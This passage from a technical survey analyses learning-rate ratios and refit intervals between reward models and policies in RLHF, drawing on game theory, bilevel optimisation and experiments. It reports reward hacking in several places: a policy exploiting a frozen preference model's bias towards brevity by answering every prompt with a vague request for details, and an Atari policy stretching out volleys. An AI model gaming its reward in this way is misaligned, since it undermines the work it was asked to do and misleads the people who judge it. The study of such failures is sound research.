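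| Gain in predicted outcome | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Model's loss above the noise level | 0.4 | 0.25 |

When people lead, a shift of size $m$ causes the refitted model to shrink its coefficients by a factor of $1+m^2$, so the gain is $m/(1+m^2)$. The gain is largest at $m=1$, because beyond that point the smaller coefficients outweigh the larger shift. When the model leads, its coefficients stay fixed while people respond, so people shift as far as their budget $B$ allows. Both sides therefore do better when people lead if $B$ exceeds 1. For smaller budgets, the two orders give the same result.

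For logistic regression, Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides do at least as well when people lead as when they follow. Their simulations used 100 data points and 50,000 rounds, with 200 fast updates per round. Both sides did clearly better when people led if $B$ was 2 and 10% or 50% of the labels were positive. The difference vanished when 90% were positive or $B$ was 1.

These results don't show that a fast reward model is always better. In general, either side may prefer to lead or to follow. The paper also notes that if both sides prefer to lead and can choose their speed, each may keep slowing down to make the other follow.

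### What a gradient learner leaves out

The people in the regression example stop at a shift of 1 because they anticipate the refit. A policy trained by ordinary gradient steps wouldn't anticipate it. The current coefficients would still reward a larger shift at every step, so the policy would continue to 2, however quickly the model was refitted. The result would be the same as if the model had led.

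The missing part is easy to identify. As before, let $y$ be the slow learner, $x$ the fast one and $\xi(y)$ the fast learner's settled value. If the slow learner's loss is $L(x,y)$, a leader should follow the total derivative

$$\frac{d}{dy}L(\xi(y),y) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\,\xi'(y)$$

An ordinary gradient step uses only the first term, which treats the fast learner as fixed. The second term accounts for how the fast learner responds to the slow one, and some bilevel formulations of RLHF include a term like it.

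In a zero-sum game, the fast learner maximises the same function that the slow one minimises, so $\partial L/\partial x$ is zero once the fast learner has settled. The second term then disappears, and a slow gradient learner behaves as a leader without any special algorithm. This is one reason why the theory is most complete for zero-sum games. RLHF isn't zero-sum, because the reward model is fitted to match the raters' judgements, not to lower the policy's score.

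### Gradient descent-ascent with a finite ratio

Gradient descent-ascent is the simplest algorithm for a zero-sum game. One learner descends the gradient of a function $f$ while the other ascends it:

$$y' = -\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}, \qquad x' = \rho\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

The update ratio $\rho$ is the inverse of $\varepsilon$ in the singular perturbation equations. The natural target is a strict local minmax point, where both gradients are zero. At such a point, $f$ curves downwards in the fast learner's variable $x$, and the reduced function $\max_x f(x,y)$, which includes the fast learner's response, curves upwards in the slow learner's variable $y$.

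With equal learning rates, the algorithm can miss such points and settle at others that solve neither learner's problem. Jin and colleagues showed in 2020 that both faults disappear as the ratio goes to infinity, but no real training run has an infinite ratio. In *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, Fiez and Ratliff (2020) proved that a finite one is enough:

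- A sufficiently regular critical point is stable for every ratio above some finite $\rho^*$ if and only if it is a strict local minmax point.
- If a stable critical point is not a strict local minmax point, there is a finite $\rho_0$ above which it is unstable.

The exploitation model from the section on singular perturbation shows the first result at work. Its equations are gradient descent-ascent on

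$$f = -\tfrac12 e^2 + 4er - 2r^2$$

where the policy minimises over $e$, the reward model maximises over $r$, and the reward model's speed is $b=4\rho$. The resting point at zero is a strict local minmax point, because $f$ curves downwards in $r$ and the reduced function is $\tfrac32e^2$. The pair is stable when $b$ exceeds 1, so $\rho^*=1/4$. The point isn't a Nash equilibrium. With the penalty held at zero, the policy could lower $f$ by moving in either direction.

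Another invented function, $f=y^2+2xy+\tfrac12x^2$, illustrates the second result. At equal learning rates the pair settles at zero. The fast learner is supposed to maximise $f$, but when $y=0$, $f=\tfrac12x^2$, which is smallest at zero. The pair stays there because the policy's pull towards zero outweighs the fast learner's push away from it. Raising $\rho$ above 2 reverses this balance and makes the point unstable. A pair of learners can therefore look settled only because $\rho$ is too low for the fast learner to move away from a minimum.

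Fiez and Ratliff also show how to calculate $\rho^*$ exactly. The calculation requires the second derivatives of $f$ at the critical point, which developers do not know before training and could hardly compute for a large network. The theorem is also local, meaning that it describes what happens near a critical point but does not predict whether training will reach one, or which one.

### Two learning rates in adversarial training

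Generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in 2014, made the update ratio a practical concern. In a GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Developers often updated the discriminator several times for each generator update. In 2017 Heusel and colleagues proposed the two time-scale update rule, which instead gives each network its own learning rate. They used Borkar's theorem to argue that training converges to a local Nash equilibrium.

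Fiez and Ratliff's result suggests that local minmax points are a better description of where such training can settle than local Nash equilibria. Every strict local Nash equilibrium is a local minmax point and is stable at any ratio, but other local minmax points, like the one in the exploitation model, are stable only if the follower is fast enough.

Timescale separation isn't always essential in GANs. Fiez and Ratliff show that training with a penalty on the discriminator's gradients is locally stable at every positive ratio if the generator can reproduce the real data exactly and some other conditions hold. The ratio still affects the speed of convergence. In experiments on the CIFAR-10 and CelebA image datasets, image quality improved when they tuned the ratio together with the penalty and the averaging of the generator's parameters.

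A GAN's discriminator resembles a reward model that developers refit online, but its labels cost nothing because every generated image is known to be fake. Developers who copied a GAN's update ratio in RLHF would have to pay for the labels that ratio requires.

### Inverse reinforcement learning: a fast policy and a slow reward

Actor-critic methods normally pair a slow policy with a fast critic, though critic-actor methods reverse the speeds. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an expert is pursuing from demonstrations, can pair a fast policy with a slow reward function.

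Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, look for the reward under which the expert's actions are most probable. They assume that the expert follows the best policy for that reward, with a bonus for randomness that makes the best policy unique. If $R_\phi$ is the total discounted reward of a trajectory, the gradient of the likelihood is

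$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi R_\phi\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi R_\phi\big]$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the best policy for the current reward. An update raises the reward for what the expert does and lowers it for what that policy does. The formula is exact only if the second average uses $\pi_\phi$, so the policy has to keep up with the reward. Older algorithms retrained the policy fully before every reward update, at great expense.

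Zeng and colleagues alternate one policy improvement with one reward step. Their policy improvement converges at an exponential rate for a fixed reward, and they slow the reward by giving it a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ in a run of $K$ iterations. Let $\Delta_k$ be the largest difference between the action values of the current policy and those of the best policy for the current reward. The proof shows that

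$$\Delta_k \le \gamma\,\Delta_{k-1} + 2L\,\|\phi_k-\phi_{k-1}\|$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $L$ bounds how fast the best policy's action values change with the reward. If each reward step has length $s$, the lag settles at no more than $2Ls/(1-\gamma)$, or $20Ls$ at $\gamma=0.9$. Halving the reward's steps halves this bound.

The average policy error and the average squared gradient of the likelihood both shrink as $K^{-1/2}$. If the reward is linear in its parameters, the likelihood is concave and the algorithm approaches the global optimum. For other rewards, the theorem guarantees only convergence to a stationary point. The theorem assumes that the algorithm can calculate the policy's action values exactly.

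*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and extends the theory to rewards represented by two-layer neural networks. The algorithm also learns a third quantity, an estimate of the action values, and updates it once per iteration. After $K$ iterations, the errors are on the order of $K^{-1/8}$ plus a term that shrinks as the networks become wider. Halving the $K^{-1/8}$ term takes 256 times as many iterations, compared with four times for a $K^{-1/2}$ term. For very wide networks the problem becomes nearly concave, so the algorithm approaches a global optimum.

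The paper also analyses a nested version that makes $k+2$ value updates before reward update $k+1$. Its error shrinks as $K^{-1/4}$ in the number of reward updates $K$, which require about $K^2/2$ value updates. Measured in value updates, the error of both algorithms shrinks at the same rate, but the nested one changes the reward far less often. If reward updates took most of the compute, these bounds would favour longer blocks of policy training.

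Zhang and colleagues ran 10 episodes of policy training for every reward step in their robot simulations. With a single expert demonstration, their method had the highest average score on three of four tasks.

Like inverse reinforcement learning, RLHF with infrequent refits pairs a slow reward with a fast policy, but it lacks an important safeguard. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward update subtracts an average over the policy's own trajectories, so when the policy exploits a flaw in the reward, the update lowers the reward there without any new human data. The update for a reward model fitted only to comparisons has no such term.

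### Preference games between two policies

Some recent methods for language models set the update ratio deliberately, but both learners are policies. The preference model that judges their answers stays frozen, so these ratios do not indicate how fast a reward model should learn.

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, train a leader to answer a prompt and a follower to improve on that answer after seeing it. The leader is trained to write answers that the follower cannot easily beat. In the basic algorithm, the follower's learning rate is $\kappa$ times the leader's. The language-model version saves memory by using one network for both roles, so $\kappa$ no longer sets the relative speed of two separate learners and becomes the weight on the follower's part of a shared loss.

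They tested several weights on two small Qwen models. The scores below are average preference rates over the original model on validation prompts:

| Model size | $\kappa$ | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 1 | 0.761 | 0.784 |
| 0.5 billion | 5 | 0.723 | 0.806 |
| 0.5 billion | 10 | 0.710 | 0.783 |
| 1.5 billion | 1 | 0.850 | 0.851 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 | 0.720 | 0.818 |

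On the smaller model, a weight of 5 gave the best follower but made the leader somewhat worse, and a weight of 10 made both worse. On the larger model, a weight of 1 gave the highest scores, but Pásztor and colleagues found that the model had learned to answer every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. The policy had exploited the frozen preference model's bias towards brevity and simplicity, so choosing the weight $\kappa$ by score alone would have selected the worst behaviour.

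Formenti, Agrawal and Garg used a similar game to find a preference model's mistakes in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (October 2026). They trained five preference models on separate data and froze them. The follower looks for an answer that makes the five disagree when they compare it with the leader's, while the leader tries to keep disagreement low. Comparisons with high disagreement are candidates for human labelling.

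Early runs were often unstable, and an ordinary learning-rate warm-up didn't help. Formenti and colleagues therefore raised the ratio of the follower's learning rate to the leader's from 1 to 2.5 over the first 50 of 500 steps, while also raising the leader's rate. They had tried follower rates up to 2.5 times higher than the one they chose and warm-ups as short as 15 steps. They picked the lowest rate and the longest warm-up based on stability and the number of candidates the game produced.

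On new prompts, the five models disagreed strongly and reached the wrong verdict in 9.6% of the trained pair's comparisons, against 4.4% of the untrained pair's. A large language model supplied the ratings in place of humans. Wrong verdicts were still more common overall for the untrained pair, at 34.3% against 19.4%, so the game made errors easier to spot but not more common.

For a finite set of prompts and answers, Formenti and colleagues also prove that a version of the algorithm converges exponentially to a unique equilibrium. Their proof requires the follower to learn faster than the leader, after weighting each learning rate by the strength of that player's KL penalty. But the follower sees the leader's actual answer, so its best reply doesn't depend on how often the leader gives that answer. The leader's policy therefore can't disturb the follower's learning, and the bounds in the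 proof would still go to zero if the leader were faster. Since the ratio affects only how quickly the players converge in this idealised game, the instability in the real runs must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as noisy gradients or neural networks that share parameters across answers.

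## RLHF written as a coupled system, and a limit on the refit interval

In RLHF, the policy writes the answers that raters compare, so it determines what the reward model is fitted to. Let $\phi$ be the reward model's parameters and $\theta$ the policy's. Let $L(\phi,\theta)$ be the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of answers from the policy $\pi_\theta$, and let $J(\phi,\theta)$ be the policy's objective, its expected score minus the KL penalty. If developers refit on fresh comparisons after every batch, the two updates are, apart from noise,

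$$\phi_{n+1} = \phi_n - a_n\nabla_\phi L(\phi_n,\theta_n), \qquad \theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + b_n\nabla_\theta J(\phi_n,\theta_n)$$

The reward model's settled value is its best fit to the current policy's answers:

$$\xi(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi L(\phi,\theta)$$

How strongly the policy disturbs the reward model depends on how far $\xi(\theta)$ moves when $\theta$ changes.

The answer-length example can be made exact. Suppose the raters' underlying reward for an answer of $\ell$ words is $-(\ell-300)^2/20{,}000$, which peaks at 300 words. A policy with average length $\mu$ writes one answer of $\mu-25$ words and one of $\mu+25$ words, and the reward model can only learn a slope $s$, a fixed reward per extra word. The longer answer's true advantage is $(300-\mu)/200$, and the reward model predicts $50s$. The best slope is therefore

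$$\xi(\mu) = \frac{300-\mu}{10{,}000}$$

It is 0.02 for a policy that averages 100 words, zero at 300 words and $-0.02$ at 500.

### Why more data from the starting policy does not help

Ackermann and colleagues argue that unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers lead only to $\xi(\theta_0)$, where $\theta_0$ are the starting policy's parameters. The policy gradient at a later $\theta$ should use scores from $\xi(\theta)$, so from the second update onwards the gradient generally contains an error that more old data cannot remove. Standard RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and policy training.

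In the length example, a reward model fitted at 100 words predicts that the longer answer wins 73% of the time, which is correct for answers of 75 and 125 words. When the policy reaches an average of 500 words, the model still predicts 73%, but raters choose the longer answer only 27% of the time. The loss on these pairs is 1.04, compared with 0.69 for guessing at random and 0.58 for the best slope. Another million comparisons at 100 words would estimate the slope of 0.02 more precisely but would not reduce the excess loss of 0.46.

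A larger reward model would remove this error, since it could learn a curve instead of a line, but it wouldn't remove misspecification that comes from the Bradley-Terry model itself. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. No assignment of scores reproduces these choices. If the policy mostly writes A and B, the best fit puts A about 1.39 above B. If it writes all three equally often, the best fit gives them equal scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore recommends a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts which one wins. With unlimited data and enough capacity, its best fit doesn't depend on which policy wrote the answers, whereas a reward model has to be relearned in every round.

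### When the target stops moving

The comparison with critics showed that a reward model's target stays still when the model can represent the raters' preferences exactly and its data are varied enough to identify them. The first condition isn't enough by itself. Suppose the reward model can learn a curve, $\alpha\ell+\beta\ell^2$, that can represent the true preferences. Comparisons of 75 with 125 words establish only that $50\alpha+10{,}000\beta=1$. The true values, $\alpha=0.03$ and $\beta=-0.00005$, satisfy this equation, but so do $\alpha=0.02$ and $\beta=0$, for which the reward rises with length without limit. Comparisons of 125 with 175 words would supply a second equation and determine both parameters, after which refits would only reduce noise.

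Language models give every possible answer some positive probability, so unlimited data from the starting policy would in principle cover every answer, but real datasets are finite. Ackermann and colleagues reweight old comparisons, multiplying the two answers' probability ratios (new policy over old) to get each pair's weight. Their bound on the error is proportional to the largest weight $W$ and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If the new policy makes some answers 10 times as likely, $W$ can be 100, and keeping the same bound would take 10,000 times as many comparisons.

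*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* analyzes an online procedure that fits the reward to all comparisons so far and trains the policy fully in every round. Its guarantee covers a well-specified case where the true reward is a linear function of known features. To improve coverage, the reward fit includes a bonus for rewards under which some policy could do much better than a fixed baseline, which encourages the policy to try answers that the data have not ruled out. The total shortfall over $N$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt N$, so the average shortfall per round halves when $N$ quadruples. The theorem places no limit on how far the policy moves between refits, but its constant can be huge because it contains a factor of $\exp(2R+R/\lambda)$, where $R$ bounds the size of the reward parameters and $\lambda$ is the KL coefficient. With $R=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, this factor is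 about 163,000.

### Repeated refitting as a search for a fixed point

When the target does move, repeated refits may not converge. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies this problem for any model whose use changes the data it is later applied to, such as a credit score that leads people to change their behaviour. It calls a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it has induced gives the same model back. Wolf and colleagues point out that iterated RLHF is an instance of this problem. Refitting a stable reward model on answers from a policy optimised against it leaves it unchanged, so it is already as accurate as it can be on those answers.

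Retraining converges to a unique stable model under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex in the model's parameters, with curvature at least $\gamma$, since convexity alone does not guarantee convergence. Its gradient must change by at most $\beta$ times any change in the parameters or the data. The data distribution must move by at most $\epsilon$ times the change in parameters, with $\epsilon<\gamma/\beta$. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$.

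The KL penalty affects $\epsilon$. In the length example, suppose that a slope of 0.01 raises the fully trained policy's average length by 50 words from its starting value of 100. Repeated full refits then produce average lengths of 100, 200, 150, 175 and so on, converging to about 167 words. Halving the KL coefficient doubles that increase to 100 words for the same slope, and the average length then alternates between 100 and 300 words forever.

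Wolf and colleagues doubt that the third condition holds for real policies, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that PPO finds. The formula for the policy's settled value supports their doubt. If a refit changes the gap between two answers' scores by 0.01, it changes their relative odds by a factor of $e^{0.01/\lambda}$. This factor is 1.22 at $\lambda=0.05$, the coefficient Ackermann and colleagues used, and about 22,000 at $\lambda=0.001$, which Bai and colleagues used. With such a weak penalty, the policy's response to a refit probably depends much more on how long developers train it than on $\lambda$.

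### The bilevel formulation

Many theoretical papers treat RLHF as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem contains the solution of another:

$$\min_\phi\; \Phi(\phi) = L(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)), \qquad \theta^*(\phi)\in\arg\max_\theta J(\phi,\theta)$$

The reward model is at the upper level and the policy at the lower level. The upper level evaluates each reward model on answers from a policy fully trained against it, so the formulation accounts for the data shift that an ordinary fit leaves out. The formulation also makes the policy the fast learner and the reward model the leader.

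If the policy's best response is unique and smooth, the gradient is the total derivative that any leader should follow:

$$\nabla\Phi = \frac{\partial L}{\partial\phi} + \left(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}$$

An ordinary refit uses only the first term. The second term changes the reward model so that the policy moves towards answers on which the reward model predicts better. If repeated ordinary refits converge, they therefore converge to a performatively stable model, which may not minimise $\Phi$.

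Minimising $\Phi$ isn't necessarily better for users, because $\Phi$ only measures prediction accuracy. In the length example with the stronger KL penalty, the stable policy averages 167 words, while the minimum of $\Phi$ is at about 150, further from the 300 words that raters like best. Raters' choices are harder to predict near 300 words, because the two answers being compared are almost equally good. The second term therefore favours a policy whose answers are easier to rank.

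Computing that term directly requires second derivatives of the policy's objective, which are impractical for a large network. Most recent methods avoid them by training a second policy, $\theta_\sigma$, to maximise $J-\sigma L$ for a small $\sigma$. The gradient is then approximately

$$\nabla\Phi \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial\phi}(\phi,\theta_\sigma) + \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}(\phi,\theta^*) - \frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}(\phi,\theta_\sigma)\right)$$

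A step against this gradient lowers the reward for the first policy's behavior and raises it for the second's. Inverse reinforcement learning makes a similar correction, with the expert in place of the second policy.

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, proved that a related penalty method converges on problems with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem assumes smooth objectives and a nearly optimal policy at every reward update. They also compared their method with Christiano and colleagues' original one on Atari games, using labels generated from the true scores. Their method scored higher on BeamRider and MsPacman. The two methods reached similar scores on Seaquest, but the original was less stable.

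*On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to neural networks. Its algorithm needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-7/2}$ samples to reduce the squared shortfall in the upper-level objective to about $\epsilon$. It makes on the order of $\epsilon^{-1/2}$ reward updates, each preceded by $\epsilon^{-1}$ policy updates with $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples apiece. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and all constants set to 1, that makes 10 reward updates, 1,000 policy updates and 10 million samples. Because the second policy's objective includes the preference loss, the algorithm also collects about $\epsilon^{-1}$ labelled pairs at each policy update, or 100,000 comparisons in total in this example.

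The result rests on several assumptions:

- The gradients of the upper-level objective and of the second policy's objective are at least proportional to the distance from the best achievable value, which rules out poor local optima.
- The policy's log-probabilities and the rewards change smoothly with their parameters, and every direction in the policy's parameter space affects its behaviour.
- A policy whose expected reward is close to the optimum also has parameters close to the optimal ones.
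- The policy and critic networks can represent what they need to learn, up to errors that remain in the final bound.
- Preference gradients have bounded variance, and the best reward parameters lie in the set that the algorithm searches.

The bound also contains a term that shrinks only in proportion to the critic network's width to the power $-1/6$, so halving that term requires a network 64 times as wide.

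Several results use weaker assumptions or fewer samples. In *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) also obtained $\epsilon^{-7/2}$, for finite tables of states and actions. They calculate the policy's response from the equations that an entropy-regularised optimum satisfies, without assuming that the policy's optimisation problem is convex. In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) removed the inner loop, so the reward and the policy both update in every iteration, with the reward on a slower timescale. This single-loop algorithm keeps improving as it runs, whereas nested algorithms fix the length of the inner loop in advance for a target accuracy and don't improve beyond it.

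Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, reached a sample complexity of $\epsilon^{-2}$ with constant ratios between the step sizes of the reward, policy and critic. The gradient divides the difference between two policies by a small number, which would magnify independent sampling noise. Their gain comes from evaluating both policies on the same trajectories, so that most of the noise cancels.

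| Result | Setting | Policy training per reward update | Samples | At $\epsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaur, Bedi and colleagues | Neural networks | Long inner loop | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ | $10^7$ |
| Yang and colleagues | Finite table | Inner loop | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ | $10^7$ |
| Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues | Finite table, fixed entropy bonus | One update | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | $10^6$ |
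| Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues | Finite table, bonus fades to zero | One update | $\epsilon^{-10}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal | Specified neural networks | One update | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $10^4$ |

In every row except the first, $\epsilon$ is the squared gradient of the upper-level objective, so these results guarantee a stationary point, but it may not be a good one.

The jump to $\epsilon^{-10}$ shows how much the theory relies on regularisation. Without regularisation, two answers with equal scores can share the probability in any proportion, and a tiny change in the reward can move all of it from one to the other, so the policy's best response is neither unique nor continuous. A KL or entropy term makes the best response unique and continuous if the policy can represent any distribution, but not for every network. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal construct a smooth policy that gives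 every answer positive probability but can still get stuck at a suboptimal point. They recover a unique response by making the KL penalty strong enough to keep the policy near its reference, and their guarantee applies only to responses in that region. Their theorem does allow a misspecified preference model.

*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) studies policies that must also satisfy constraints, such as a limit on unsafe answers. It replaces the ideal best response with the policy that a given training algorithm actually returns, averaged over the algorithm's randomness. This average changes smoothly with the reward even if the ideal response jumps. The method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-8}$ samples to reach accuracy $\epsilon$ at both levels.

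All of these algorithms update the reward model in small gradient steps. RLHF practitioners often train the policy for a long time and then refit the reward model completely, and the convergence theorems don't cover such large changes to the reward model.

### Full refits at intervals

The model of exploitation and penalty from the section on singular perturbation illustrates the effect of large jumps. Its constants are invented, so the resulting thresholds are not recommendations for real training runs. Exploitation still follows $e'=e-4r$, but the penalty $r$ now stays fixed between refits. Every $T$ units of time, a full refit sets $r$ to the current value of $e$.

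If exploitation is $e_n$ just after a refit, then $r=e_n$, and solving the equation over the next interval gives

$$e_{n+1} = (4-3e^{T})\,e_n$$

where $e^T$ is the exponential function. Exploitation dies away if the factor lies between $-1$ and 1. It equals $-1$ when $e^T=5/3$, so the longest stable interval is $T=\ln(5/3)$, or about 0.51. Beyond that limit, each refit corrects the previous error but the policy overshoots by more than the original error before the next refit.

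A KL penalty does not necessarily allow longer refit intervals. For small changes, its pull is proportional to $e$, so a penalty that subtracts $2e$ from the policy's equation turns it into $e'=-e-4r$. With continuous refitting, the coupled system is then stable at any positive speed $b$. With full refits at intervals of $T$, the factor becomes $5e^{-T}-4$, which reaches $-1$ at the same limit of 0.51.

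| Interval $T$ | Factor without KL penalty | Factor with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | $-0.48$ | $-0.65$ |
| 0.6 | $-1.47$ | $-1.26$ |
| 1.0 | $-4.15$ | $-2.16$ |

Just after a refit, the KL penalty and the reward model push exploitation in the same direction, so it reaches zero sooner, after 0.22 units of time instead of 0.29. The outdated reward model keeps pushing after that point, while the KL penalty starts to pull back. The two effects of the KL penalty cancel exactly at the limit because it has changed the growth rate from 1 to $-1$. For a general rate $a$, with $|a|<4$, the limit is

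$$T^* = \frac1a\ln\frac{4+a}{4-a}$$

which is the same for $a$ and $-a$. A stronger penalty does help. The limit is 0.65 at $a=-3$, and it disappears at $a=-4$. At that point the policy's response to a fixed reward model is no larger than the error the reward model was fitted to, so even training to convergence can't amplify it.

The limit also depends on how much of the correction only a refit can supply. Suppose the reward model already represents a share $1-\kappa$ of the penalty correctly for all policies, so that without a KL penalty

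$$e' = e - 4(1-\kappa)e - 4\kappa r$$

At $\kappa=1$ this is the original model. At $\kappa=0$ the reward model is well specified, and the policy follows $e'=-3e$ without refits. At $\kappa=0.5$ the longest stable interval is 1.10, about twice the original limit, and for $\kappa$ up to 0.375 every interval is stable. A more flexible reward model or broader initial data could therefore allow longer intervals between refits, as a stronger KL penalty does, but without constraining the policy.

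After each refit, Ackermann and colleagues measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting one, because the refitted reward model is most accurate near the latest policy. In the illustration, this replaces $-2e$ with $-2(e-e_n)$. The factor becomes $3e^{-T}-2$, and the limit on the refit interval rises from 0.51 to 1.10.

If the reference moves between rounds, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not in total. If the reward stays the same and the policy converges in every round, $n$ rounds have the same effect as one round with the KL coefficient divided by $n$. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for a method that trains the policy directly on preferences. The result applies when each round uses the previous policy as its reference and the preferences are strongly transitive, which roughly means that they rank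 the answers consistently. Under these conditions, the advantages add up over the rounds until the policy produces only one answer. The starting policy has little influence on whether this happens.

### Partial refits and pooled data

The KL-penalised pair is stable under arbitrarily slow continuous refitting but unstable under full refits every 0.6 units of time. The difference is the size of the refits, since the continuous reward model takes many small steps and the other takes a few large ones. The age of the reward model's information can't explain it. At $b=1$, a continuously refitted reward model lags the policy by about one unit of time on average, and so does one refitted fully every two units. Yet the first pair is stable, while in the second each interval multiplies the error by $-3.3$.

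Suppose a refit moves the penalty only a fraction $h$ of the way to its settled value:

$$r_{n+1} = (1-h)\,r_n + h\,e_{n+1}$$

If the KL-penalised policy trains to convergence in each round, it reaches $e_{n+1}=-4r_n$, and therefore

$$r_{n+1} = (1-5h)\,r_n$$

The error shrinks only if $h$ is below 0.4. A full refit ($h=1$) multiplies the error by $-4$, a refit with $h=0.3$ multiplies it by $-0.5$, and one with $h=0.2$ removes it in one round. The bilevel algorithms work in this regime, keeping the policy near its best response and updating the reward in small steps.

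For shorter intervals the permitted range is wider:

| Interval $T$ | Stable $h$ without KL penalty | Stable $h$ with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 to 1 | Up to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.92 | Up to 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 0.63 to 0.70 | Up to 0.70 |
| 2.0 | None | Up to 0.49 |
| Until convergence | None | Up to 0.40 |

Without a KL penalty, a refit can also be too small, because exploitation grows by a factor of $e^T$ between refits and $h$ must exceed $1-e^{-T}$ to offset that growth. For short intervals, this reduces to the earlier condition that the reward model's speed $b$ must exceed 1.

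Developers could make a partial refit by averaging the scores of the old and new reward models, or by taking only a few gradient steps from the old parameters. Pooling old and new comparisons has a similar effect. If every round adds a batch of the same size, and the pooled fit is the average of the fits to the separate batches, then the newest of $n$ batches has a weight of $h=1/n$. For the KL-penalised policy trained to convergence, with an initial penalty error of 1, refits on fresh data alone give errors of $-4$, 16, $-64$ and 256, while refits on all the data so far give $-1.5$, 1, $-0.25$ and 0. The first pooled refit still makes the error larger, because the newer of the two batches has a weight of 0.5, above the limit of 0.4.

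Research on models trained on their own output describes a similar effect. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey, cites a proof that retraining a generative model converges if a small enough part of its new training data comes from earlier models. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) also notes that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise such loops. In RLHF, comparisons of the starting policy's answers could serve as the real data, because later reward models can't change them. In the illustration, the policy could train to convergence if every refit used a fixed mixture of the original batch and the newest one, with a weight below 0.25 on the newest. But the policy and reward model would then settle at a different point, because the reward model would always be partly fitted to the starting policy.

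Equal pooling gives each new batch less weight than the last. Without a KL penalty, this eventually makes refits too small. At $T=0.2$, the sixth batch has a weight of 0.17, below the minimum of 0.18. Keeping the newest batch at a constant weight would avoid this.

Pooling can also make a misspecified reward model less accurate for the current policy. In the length example, equal numbers of comparisons at 100 and 500 words give a slope of zero. The reward model then predicts a tie for every pair, although raters have a clear preference at both lengths. A reward model that could learn the curve would fit both batches, so pooling reduces accuracy least when the reward model is flexible. Wolf and colleagues' experiments, which compare pooled data with fresh data alone, test whether the gain in stability outweighs the loss of accuracy.

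## Experiments comparing frozen, periodic and online reward models

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested a version of their method with a frozen reward model, trained only on comparisons from the beginning of training. It used as many comparisons as the full method (700 on the simulated robots and 5,500 on Atari games), all made by a program with access to the true score. The frozen reward model did poorly. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves.

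They argued that the policy's behaviour had moved away from the situations in the data, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. The early clips came from an untrained policy, which presumably missed the ball far more often than it won a point. Such clips show that missing is bad but contain little evidence about scoring.

On Atari, Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward model for 200 passes over its first data before policy training began. They did this to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy", which later experiments showed is real.

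Bai and colleagues trained 52-billion-parameter policies on static and refreshed data and had human raters compare them. Each week, they added comparisons of their best policies' outputs to the existing data, then trained new models. Raters clearly preferred the policies trained on refreshed data. However, the refreshed dataset was about 20% larger, and the newer runs used better training settings.

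A controlled experiment removed both differences. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons in the original dataset, which came mostly from models without RLHF. The other learned from the same total, with about 15,000 from each of three sources: the original dataset, rejection sampling (choosing the best of several answers according to an earlier reward model) and the policies from the weekly rounds. Raters preferred the policy trained with the second reward model, so it matters which models wrote the answers even when the number of labels is fixed. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the weekly rounds, because rejection sampling also supplied better answers without policy training.

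The refreshed data were also harder to learn from. The final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of held-out comparisons from the original dataset, 70% of those from rejection sampling and 67% of those from the weekly rounds. As a policy improves, the differences between its answers become subtler, so late refits may need more comparisons than early ones to reach the same accuracy.

### Four rounds with a gold reward model

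Wolf and colleagues varied the details of periodic refitting in a smaller simulated setting. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. Each experiment had four rounds:

1. The latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold reward model chose between them.
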